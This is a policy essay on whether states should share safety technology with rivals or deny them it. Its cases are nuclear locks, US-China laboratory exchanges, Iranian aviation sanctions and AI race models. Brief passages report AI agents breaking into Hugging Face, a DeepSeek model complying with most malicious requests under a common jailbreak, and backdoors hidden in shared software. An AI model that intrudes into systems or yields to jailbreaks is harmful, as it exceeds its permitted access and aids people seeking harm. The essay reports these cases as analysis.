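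Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, think restrictions can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, because openly available models follow so closely behind the best ones. For the restrictions to last, governments would have to control which models and research anyone may publish, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could still undo them. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to work on resilience, and cite the automated tools that have long found software flaws faster than any person could. Those tools were free to everyone, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

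One reply is that a few months can matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position. Another reply is that resilience may not come in time. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record on resilience, since it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few companies takes only an order from the president. Hospitals and small towns that have neglected their computer security for years may not fix it within six months of a new model's appearance. Some defences are also slow however much anyone spends. A vaccine, for example, still needs trials and factories.

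The case for adaptation is weakest when the danger comes from the AI system itself. Societies have often dealt with criminals who had better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than their makers, and Toner is much less confident that people could adapt to those after the fact. The systems most likely to pose that danger are at the frontier, which has few developers, all of whom need enormous numbers of chips. It is therefore more practical to limit how many actors can build these systems than to limit the spread of older capabilities. A delay would be useful mainly for learning how to control the systems before anyone builds them.

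## Should a state give safety technology to a rival?

A state that cannot keep a dangerous technology from a rival may still be able to make the rival's version safer. In the earlier example of two states, helping B to be more careful lowered the joint risk, but the example assumed that the help did not advance B's programme. In practice, a safety technology (a device or method that makes accidents or unauthorized use less likely) often also makes the recipient more powerful, an effect called capability spillover.

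Safety help may strengthen a rival's military. An engineer who explains why a rocket crashed may also show how to build a more reliable missile, and an army that trusts the locks on its weapons can keep more of them ready to fire. Even help with no military value can suggest that the helper has accepted the recipient's weapons, which matters if other countries are deciding whether to build their own.

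### When to condemn, attack or assist

Countries that break the rules to build nuclear weapons have trouble buying critical materials. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that this makes their arsenals more likely to be unsafe. The United States could keep condemning such a programme and hope that the country gives it up, attack before the weapons are ready, or drop the demand for disarmament and help make the weapons safe.

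Feaver and Niou use a series of formal models to conclude that the right choice depends on American preferences, the kind of country and how far its nuclear programme has come. Roughly, a purist in Washington puts preventing any new nuclear state first, while a pragmatist will accept a safe arsenal once prevention has failed. The country may be large or small, friendly or hostile, and cautious or reckless. Its programme passes through four phases: before it has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, and after full deployment.

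A simplified example with invented figures shows how the best choice can change. Suppose a newcomer's possession of the bomb does the United States 40 points of harm, and the danger of accidents and theft from an unsafe arsenal adds another 40. American help would cut that danger to 10 points but add 10 points of harm by encouraging other countries to build bombs. The total harm from assisting is therefore always 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 points. The expected harm from condemning is 80 points multiplied by the chance that the pressure fails. The expected harm from attacking is the harm from the war plus 80 points multiplied by the chance that the attack fails.

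| Phase | Chance that pressure works | Chance that an attack works | Price of the war | Condemn | Attack | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon yet | 70% | 80% | 20 | **24** | 36 | 60 |
| Weapon built, not deployed | 20% | 80% | 20 | 64 | **36** | 60 |
| Full deployment | 5% | 20% | 100 | 76 | 164 | **60** |

With these figures, the United States should condemn at first, attack if pressure fails, and assist if it has missed its chance to attack. Attacking is best in the middle phase only because the newcomer is too small to retaliate heavily. If the loss from war were 100 points, assisting would be best as soon as the weapon exists. The United States should also assist a friendly newcomer sooner. If the newcomer's having the bomb harms the United States by only 5 points, the loss in the middle phase is 25 points for assisting, 29 for attacking and 36 for condemning. A purist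 who puts the harm of encouraging others at 30 points rather than 10 would keep condemning even after full deployment, because the loss would be 76 points for condemning and 80 for assisting.

Feaver and Niou model a small enemy such as North Korea with a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what type of opponent it faces and looks for clues in the other's actions. Each side tries to bring about the outcome it prefers. For North Korea, this is the one in which the United States never attacks, whatever type of government it has, and for the United States it is the one in which North Korea never deploys its weapons, whatever type it is.

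A newcomer that can work out the last row of the table has a reason to deploy its weapons quickly, because it knows that the United States will prefer to help once they are in place. The United States can insist that it will never help, but the newcomer knows that the United States would do better to break its word after the weapons are deployed.

An established nuclear rival is a simpler case. By 1961 nobody in Washington expected to persuade the Soviet Union to give up its arsenal, or to destroy it without unacceptable losses, so the United States only had to decide whether to help make the arsenal safer.

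### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, largely because it kept weapons on allied bases in Europe, where someone might seize or misuse them.

Early permissive action links (PALs) were little more than combination locks. A thief who tried one four-digit code every five seconds could try all 10,000 in about 14 hours. Later versions shut down after a few wrong codes, so a thief with five guesses at a four-digit lock would have one chance in 2,000. Engineers also put the newer locks deep inside the warhead, where a thief could not bypass them without ruining the weapon. This placement makes them harder to share than a combination lock, which can be described in general terms, because fitting an advanced PAL to a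 foreign warhead requires learning a good deal about how that warhead works.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, centres on this difference. It compares four occasions when the United States considered sharing nuclear safety and security technology with another nuclear power.

| Possible recipient | Period | Technology | Ties between engineers | Decision |
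|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic PALs | Few | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex systems | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex systems | Weak | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex systems | Strong | Shared |

The Soviet case required almost no cooperation. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the American locks in a public speech. The Soviet Union mainly needed the idea, and its engineers could work out a version for their own weapons.

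Complex systems also need tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Engineers pass it on by working together, often for years. They have to judge how much to reveal, and each side must trust the other not to spy during visits. The recipient also runs a risk, because a lock designed by a rival might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon, as Pakistani officials feared.

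American and Russian weapons scientists built such trust after the Soviet Union collapsed. Early American help included simple items such as armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit. An agreement signed in December 1994 let the two countries' laboratories exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. The United States had no comparable relationship with Pakistan. After 2001 it paid for equipment and training to guard nuclear sites there but did not supply PALs.

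PALs could also have made Pakistan's weapons more dangerous. US officials thought that firmer control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, according to *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organization RAND. Suppose that weapons stored in pieces carry a 0.1% yearly risk of unauthorized use, assembled weapons without PALs 1%, and assembled weapons with PALs 0.2%. PALs then cut the risk from an assembled weapon by a factor of five, but if Pakistan assembles its weapons only because it has PALs, the risk doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

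### Was it trust, politics or the risk of proliferation?

Two simpler explanations compete with Ding's finding. One is that leaders may refuse to help a rival because their opponents will accuse them of aiding the enemy. But Kennedy's officials told the Soviet Union about PALs at one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, while their successors withheld complex systems from China in the calmer 1990s, which is the reverse of what we would expect if political hostility alone explained these decisions.

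The other explanation is that helping a new nuclear power rewards it for breaking the rules. This fits Pakistan quite well, since it first tested its weapons only in 1998. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear members to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make bombs. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1967, so Pakistan is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state. But this explanation cannot account for the different treatment of Russia and China, because the treaty recognizes both as nuclear-weapon states.

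American officials nevertheless used the treaty as a reason to refuse China. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, where his hosts asked for American help with PALs. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, reports that the Department of Energy refused because it thought the treaty forbade such help. Agnew considered the refusal very short-sighted. China had exploded its first bomb in 1964, so the treaty's ban on helping non-nuclear states did not obviously apply, though American secrecy law might still have prevented the help.

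The comparison between Russia and China supports Ding's account, but it does not separate the effect of trust from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s was poor and in turmoil, and Americans feared that its weapons might go missing, while China was stable and growing stronger. A member of Congress could vote to help Russia for reasons unrelated to friendships between engineers.

Complex safety technology is also politically harder to share. McNaughton could share his information in a lecture. A transfer that takes ten years of visits needs budgets, security clearances and repeated approval from officials, any of whom can refuse, and a hostile newspaper story can end it at any point. Trust between engineers lets them pass on the knowledge and gives officials some reason to believe that the visits are worth the risk.

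### Reviews of Chinese rocket failures

In January 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another, carrying a satellite built by Loral, veered off course seconds after launch and crashed near a village. Chinese authorities reported six deaths. Foreign customers and their insurers wanted a convincing explanation before using Long March rockets again, so engineers from Hughes and Loral took part in reviews of the accidents.

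The reviews made launches safer for the satellites and the people living under the flight path. But a space launcher and a long-range ballistic missile use similar engines, structures and guidance. The companies had also passed on their conclusions without the licences that American officials said they needed. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California, to investigate. Hecker writes that Loral was later said to have committed a serious violation, and that China was said to have gained "significant benefit" in the reliability of its launchers and, by extension, its missiles. Loral settled with the government for $14 million in 2002, and Hughes for $32 million.

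Reliability matters a lot to a missile force. If each missile works 80% of the time, a commander needs three to be 99% sure that at least one will reach a target, since two give only 96%. If each works 95% of the time, two are enough. An adviser who helped make that improvement would have strengthened the force as much as a factory that increased the number of missiles by half.

How much the Americans contributed is uncertain. Long March rockets went more than a decade after 1996 without a failed launch, but Chinese engineers were also tightening quality control in those years. They had strong reasons to find the faults, and might have done so without help, though perhaps more slowly.

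Congress responded with the satellite export rules that led European manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. The same law required Americans to get a munitions license before taking part in investigations of failed foreign launches. China kept launching rockets, but without American satellites to carry, it had fewer customers who could demand an outside review as a condition of their business.

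### Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

Cooperation between nuclear laboratories grew more slowly and ended more abruptly. It began with basic science in the late 1970s. From 1984, the Department of Energy trained Chinese scientists to account for nuclear material, and by July 1994 five of them had completed long visits to American laboratories. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, credits this group with laying the foundation of China's inspection safeguards, the system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

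He worried more about Chinese weapons. After he visited Beijing in 1994, he and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that China had built its arsenal mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep it safe. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point. China also did not seem to have introduced insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to detonate in a fire or a fall. Its scientists were interested in working on both safety and security.

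In October 1994 Hecker led a delegation to the weapons laboratory at Mianyang. The Chinese told the visitors that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer, but did not mention that they were conducting one that week. According to a book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads that would let China put several on one missile. China says it demonstrated insensitive explosives in a test in July 1996. The same series of tests therefore improved both the safety and the power of the arsenal, and a partner who helped with the safety work could hardly have avoided learning about the work on new warheads or contributing to it.

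The State Department approved a laboratory exchange in July 1994 but limited it to nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials from six agencies oversaw the contacts. Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged many of the early visits, had warned Hecker to come either as a scientist, dealing directly with the laboratory, or as an official, dealing with the military, with "no mixing." American oversight mixed the two roles, and Hecker writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result. He hoped that success in the permitted areas would lead back to weapons safety.

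The United States and China held their first workshops on protecting nuclear material in 1996, and in June 1998 they demonstrated a complete protection system at an institute in Beijing. By then the American government was investigating a leak, because a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China held detailed information on the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. The Cox committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories and concluded that China had stolen design information on advanced American warheads.

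*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) recounts that the committee also accused China of using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence, although independent experts disputed this. The information that surfaced in 1995 cannot have come from the programme, which held its first workshop a year later, but it might have come from earlier visits. The government held Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him.

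After the United States had made participation look like a sign of guilt, China's weapons laboratories suspended direct work with the American ones. Hecker was an architect of the programme and thinks well of it, and China adopted insensitive explosives without American help, so the loss to Chinese safety may have been modest. But the United States also lost the visits, during which its scientists had seen more of the Chinese weapons complex than any Americans before them and had learned where its safety was weakest.

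Some cooperation survived in civilian areas. The two countries worked together to protect the 2008 Beijing Olympics from radioactive attack, and later opened a nuclear security training centre outside the city. From 2014 to 2020, a Stanford University group worked with Chinese nuclear experts on problems such as smuggled material and dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive matter. Brandt and Hecker explain that the group mostly avoided questions of technology transfer by discussing what threats a security system must meet, not how to build the equipment. By then China could build whatever equipment it needed. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work.

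NTI (2026), an American nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. It helped hold an unofficial meeting of Chinese and American experts at the training centre in July 2026. In a commentary on these meetings, Thorpe argues that they show how much the two sides still agree on. Such meetings keep people acquainted, but they fall far short of the joint laboratory work that Ding considers necessary for complex devices.

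### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

The same problem is harder to see in AI, because the same code may make a system both safer and a better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) names four risks of working with a rival. Joint research might make AI more powerful in general, which would bring new dangers sooner even if nobody's lead changes. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose secrets outside AI, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers need to know about to judge how well a model could attack it. The rival might also use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

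The paper judges four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | More powerful AI in general | Help for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
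| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents, standards for securing trained models against theft, or thresholds at which a model becomes too risky to release. They are the best candidates for sharing with a rival because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Their main weakness is that governments and companies sometimes bend international standards in their own favour.

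Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, for example how much compute a developer used to train it. The checker only has to learn whether the claim is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance what the other could see. But an inspector counting chips in a data centre might also notice how the building is guarded, and a partner might build a way to cheat later into the checking tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

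Another reason to build these tools jointly is that a country is unlikely to accept a clean result from a device its rival designed alone, just as Pakistan was wary of American locks. If engineers from both sides take part from the beginning, each side has a chance to look for tricks.

Infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, is riskier to share because the same machines can train dangerous models, although a rival who misused a shared machine would be easier to catch. Evaluations test what a model can do, and to find the upper limit, testers have to get the model to perform at its best. For example, researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Sharing a technique like that with a rival makes the rival's models more capable. Tests of a model's ability to help with weapons can also reveal what the tester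 knows about weapons. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk.

These ratings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of each kind of cooperation, not the benefits. Riskier cooperation may also bring more benefit. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, while a rival with poor safety might gain the most from tests of its actual models. But simple information can also be valuable. The paper notes that early PALs were easy to explain without giving away weapon secrets, and the explanation was still useful. Similarly, any Chinese developer can learn from OpenAI's published account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, without a treaty or a visit.

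RAND is more cautious about technical work. It notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, can instil loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party as easily as respect for freedom. A test of hacking skill can also be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work inside, done largely for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which especially help developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips. Better control could also lead China to use AI in military systems where it is still not reliable enough, much as better locks might have raised Pakistan's readiness.

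RAND thinks China's researchers will probably find most of these methods themselves, but that a lead of a few months could still be worth protecting. It therefore prefers that the two countries discuss risk management, warning thresholds and accident reporting, where the United States might also learn something. When the commentary was written, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea.

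RAND's list overlaps heavily with what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, so the disagreement is mainly about joint research on verification. The nuclear record supports doing at least some of this technical work. RAND argues that the United States should get to know Chinese experts now because it may need their cooperation later. But meetings about reporting rules bring together officials and policy scholars, while engineers would be the ones inspecting data centres or testing verification chips. If Ding is right, these engineers will first need years of practice working with one another. They could reasonably get it by working on a problem with little spillover, such as proving how many chips a training run used.

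## Does denying a rival make the technology more dangerous?

Refusing to sell a rival chips or aircraft parts can make a technology less dangerous or more dangerous, whatever the effect on the leader's advantage. It may give the leading state time for its own precautions, but it may also push the rival to work faster, more secretly or with worse equipment.

### Time for the leader to be careful

A leader with no close rival can slow down without immediately losing its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a slower, steady pace. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither company would gain by changing alone, the leader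 gets somewhat ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its competitor catches up. The competitor develops at full speed throughout. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Suppose safety research is six months of full-speed work behind the leader's technology and advances at half speed. The leader would have to pause for 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months to let it catch up. A rival eight months behind would catch up with the leader after eight months, when a third of the safety gap would remain. If denial had stretched the lead to 12 months, the leader could have closed the gap. Real leads may be about this size. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country in AI is four to eight months ahead. If the leader's most advanced work halted,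 the rival would need about a year to catch up.

The extra time reduces the danger only if the leader uses it for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the pausing equilibrium disappears when the risk of disaster is low, and both companies race. A pause also leaves some risk until safety research catches up with existing systems. Hatz reviews a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who doubts that secrecy can provide much of a lead. Ord expects key ideas to leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, which would leave little time for developers who put off safety work until the end.

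### How the rival may respond

A rival that is denied a technology may neglect safety to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing means sacrificing some safety for competitive advantage, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) A leader that denied its rival chips without racing might provoke less of this reaction, but a rival that loses access to chips has little reason to believe that the leader will use the time to slow down.

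A rival denied the technology may also build its own supply. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical commentary from 2025, describes how the Chinese company Huawei set out to rebuild the whole semiconductor supply chain inside China. Foreign suppliers can't attach safety conditions to a sale once the rival no longer needs them. Self-reliance may also shorten future leads. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long the leading country has to respond to a rival, finds that a follower erases a lead faster if it depends little on knowledge spreading from the leader. Denial that makes a rival self-reliant could therefore help the leader for a few years but leave it facing a more durable competitor.

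A third response is to hide the work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also undermines mutual restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its competitor reacts, and the more tempting it is to break a pause.

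Analysts disagree about whether slowing a race makes it less dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because fierce competition already leads companies to neglect safety. The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, and thinks a faster, more open race might be steadier. Controls that slow a rival but also drive it into secrecy would reduce the danger Brundage describes and increase the one Kreps describes.

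Finally, the rival may lose safety equipment or expert help along with the technology it is denied, even if it is not racing. China's rocket engineers lost foreign accident reviewers when their rockets stopped carrying American satellites. An airline that cannot buy a new brake part flies with an old one.

### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known attempt to weigh some of these effects. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

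A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. The laggard can let the leader win, in which case it can expect

s × (1 − e).

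Or it can try to win by taking fewer precautions. To overcome the leader's advantage it has to cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is at least as good if

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e),

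and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams with full knowledge of one another. A leader whose advantage is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe.

Denial is supposed to increase Δ, but it may also increase e, because a state that has lost access to an important technology has more reason to fear what the leader will do with it.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
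|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The lead doubles and enmity stays the same | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The lead grows by half and enmity doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In the last case the leader is further ahead than before, yet a disaster is more likely. Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so denial lowers the risk if it raises the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the risk as long as enmity stays below 0.75.

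Denial could also reduce the number of competitors. If capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster in the model is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But when several teams compete, Δ is the gap between the best team and the second best. If the second-best team is another company in the leader's country, keeping chips from a foreign rival in third place doesn't change Δ, so the leader has no more room for caution than before.

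### A rival that is behind but not beaten

In this model, a longer lead never makes the leader less careful if enmity stays the same. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lead can make the laggard less careful. In the paper's model, each state chooses whether to use a risky technology now or wait until it knows how to use it more safely. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it neglects safety and gambles on winning early. The shared risk would then fall if the laggard caught up, because it could compete without taking such chances.

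The effect of denial on a hostile rival therefore depends on how far it sets the rival back. If the rival falls so far behind that it gives up, everyone is safer, but a smaller setback may make it the competitor most willing to gamble. The leader can seldom predict which will happen, as the forecasts of the Soviet bomb showed.

There is a little experimental evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 participants who played a two-person race of at least five rounds. Each round, a player could take a safe step of length 1 or an unsafe step of length 1.5. The unsafe step also earned more immediately but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe step more often than players who were ahead, and the most reliable predictor of an unsafe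 choice was the opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round.

The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test disasters that hit both sides. The results make the frustrated laggard more plausible, but they are weak evidence of how a government or a large company would act.

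### When better safety knowledge adds to the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer can be self-defeating. If states are holding back from the riskiest version, making that version safer may lead them to use it. This is risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster.

Suppose that a state counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and a rival's victory as a loss of 50. It can deploy a modest version of a weapon, with a 5% chance of disaster, or a powerful one, with a 30% chance. If no disaster occurs, it loses to its rival half the time with the modest version and a fifth of the time with the powerful one. Its expected losses are

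modest: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 50 = 28.75,

powerful: 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 0.2 × 50 = 37.

The state initially chooses the modest version. Researchers then halve the danger of the powerful version, from 30% to 15%. This lowers its expected loss to 23.5, so the state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. If the researchers had cut the danger to 3%, the state would also have switched, but the chance of disaster would have fallen.

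The result changes if the state is more hostile to its rival. If it counts the rival's victory as a loss of 90, it deploys the powerful version even when the danger is 30%, so halving the danger halves the chance of disaster. Safety help is therefore most likely to work with a rival that is already taking the largest risks, which is also the rival that politicians are least willing to help. Withholding a small safety improvement may do no harm if the rival would not deploy the dangerous version without it.

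### What the two sides know about each other

Denial usually comes with secrecy on both sides, which can raise or lower the risk in race models. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information often raises it. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that discover they are nearly equal in capability both cut their safety.

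This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax it by adding luck. In their model, if one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−0.2m)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 1 the chance is about 55%, and at m = 10 it is about 88%. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because then a small cut in safety does more to win the race. Openness about capabilities is dangerous mainly in such decisive races. When luck plays a larger part, openness makes the race safer, since a state that can see it is far behind is less likely to gamble.

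Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with long-range missiles. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a large missile force that he did not have. American planners believed they were behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles, the United States had 40. The case fits the model, but the researchers picked it as an illustration, and the build-up had other causes.

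They also consider the case where the loser's project is dangerous too. In the first row of the earlier table, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the laggard's is (1 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.2. If each project accounts for half of the total danger, average safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70% instead of 60%, even before either state changes its behaviour. In the full model, both states then take less care because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This matters for denial because a rival that loses the race may still have a dangerous laboratory.

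### What the models leave out

None of these models includes denial as a variable. To apply them to an export ban, a reader has to estimate how much the ban changes the lead and the enmity, and nobody has measured either on the models' scales. The examples therefore show whether risk rises or falls under given assumptions, but they can't predict the effect of an actual ban.

The models also assume that a team gives up speed when it takes more care. This is often true, but a developer whose system breaks down less may also progress faster. In the models, the laggard's budget is fixed, so it cannot respond to denial by spending more, as the Soviet Union did with uranium. It also cannot steal the leader's designs or attack the leader's laboratories. They also assume that the leader knows how dangerous its own project is and stops cutting safety at exactly the right point. A leader that underestimates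 the danger could use a longer lead for something other than safety.

The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu leave out agreements between the two sides. A laggard might, however, give up a dangerous project in exchange for the leader's knowledge, a bargain that Stafford and Trager (2022) model in *The IAEA Solution*. The Armstrong and Emery-Xu models also leave out the possibility that denial directly deprives a rival of safety equipment, which is the main issue in the case of Iran's airlines.

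### Civil aviation in Iran

Iran's airlines flew mainly American aircraft when the 1979 revolution turned the United States into an adversary. American sanctions then cut them off from new Boeings and most official spare parts. Airbus could not freely replace Boeing, because European airliners contain enough American parts to need American export licences. The restrictions were part of a wider effort to pressure the Iranian government, and the US government has also accused Iranian airlines of carrying weapons and fighters.

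Much as the theory of denial would predict, the airlines kept old aircraft in service, stripped grounded ones for parts, bought other parts from middlemen and turned to Russian aircraft. Parts bought through middlemen often lack reliable records, so a mechanic may not know how many hours a component has flown. Iran also assembled a Ukrainian-designed airliner, the An-140, at home. One of these planes crashed after take-off from Tehran in August 2014, killing about 40 people.

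In 2005 a report prepared for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, warned that the sanctions were endangering passengers. An airliner needs new parts, updated manuals and advice from its manufacturer for as long as it flies, and denial interrupts all of these.

Individual accidents are harder to attribute to the sanctions. In January 2011 an Iran Air Boeing 727 more than 35 years old crashed near Urmia in a snowstorm, killing 77 people. Iranian investigators blamed the weather and the crew's response to it, but listed the aircraft's old technology and the lack of a suitable simulator as contributing factors. An ATR 72 that hit a mountain in 2018, killing all 66 people on board, had flown below the safe altitude in bad weather. A Russian-built Tu-154 crashed in 2009, killing 168 people, but Russia was free to supply parts for it. The sanctions may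 have contributed indirectly, since Iran might have been flying newer Boeings without them, but that link is less direct than a missing part would be.

Iran also has high mountains, politically controlled airlines and a history of government limits on fares, any of which could make flying more dangerous. American rules allowed licences for some safety-related parts, though exporters and banks often avoided even permitted trade. Crashes are also too rare for simple comparisons to be conclusive. A country that averages two fatal crashes a decade would, by chance alone, have four or more in about 14% of decades, so a doubling would be weak evidence that its airlines had become less safe.

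The easing of sanctions in 2016 might have provided a better test, but Iran Air received only 16 new Airbus and ATR aircraft before the United States reimposed sanctions in August 2018, having left the nuclear agreement with Iran that May. Denial very likely removed some of Iran's safety margin, but the evidence does not show how many deaths resulted.

Iran's airlines were not racing anyone, so their experience is not evidence about whether competitors cut corners to win. The harm also fell mostly on people in Iran, whereas a disaster with a pathogen or an AI system could spread to the country that imposed the controls.

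### Safety practice in Chinese AI companies

American controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, might have affected Chinese safety practice in several of these ways. A company with 10,000 chips that needs 9,000 of them to keep up with competitors has 1,000 left for safety research and testing. If controls reduce its total to 9,200, only 200 remain for that work. But a company that gives up trying to build the most capable model might need fewer chips to compete and have more time for tests.

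Testing by the American government suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Commerce Department also runs the chip controls, so the center is not a neutral party, but other researchers can test DeepSeek's models because the company publishes them.

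The Cairo Review also says that some Chinese models came without the safeguards that companies such as Anthropic prioritize to prevent help with weapons, but it offers no data. It adds that Anthropic apparently tested two DeepSeek models and concluded that they posed no national security risk. Weak safeguards do little harm when a model contains no dangerous information, but they would matter much more as models improve.

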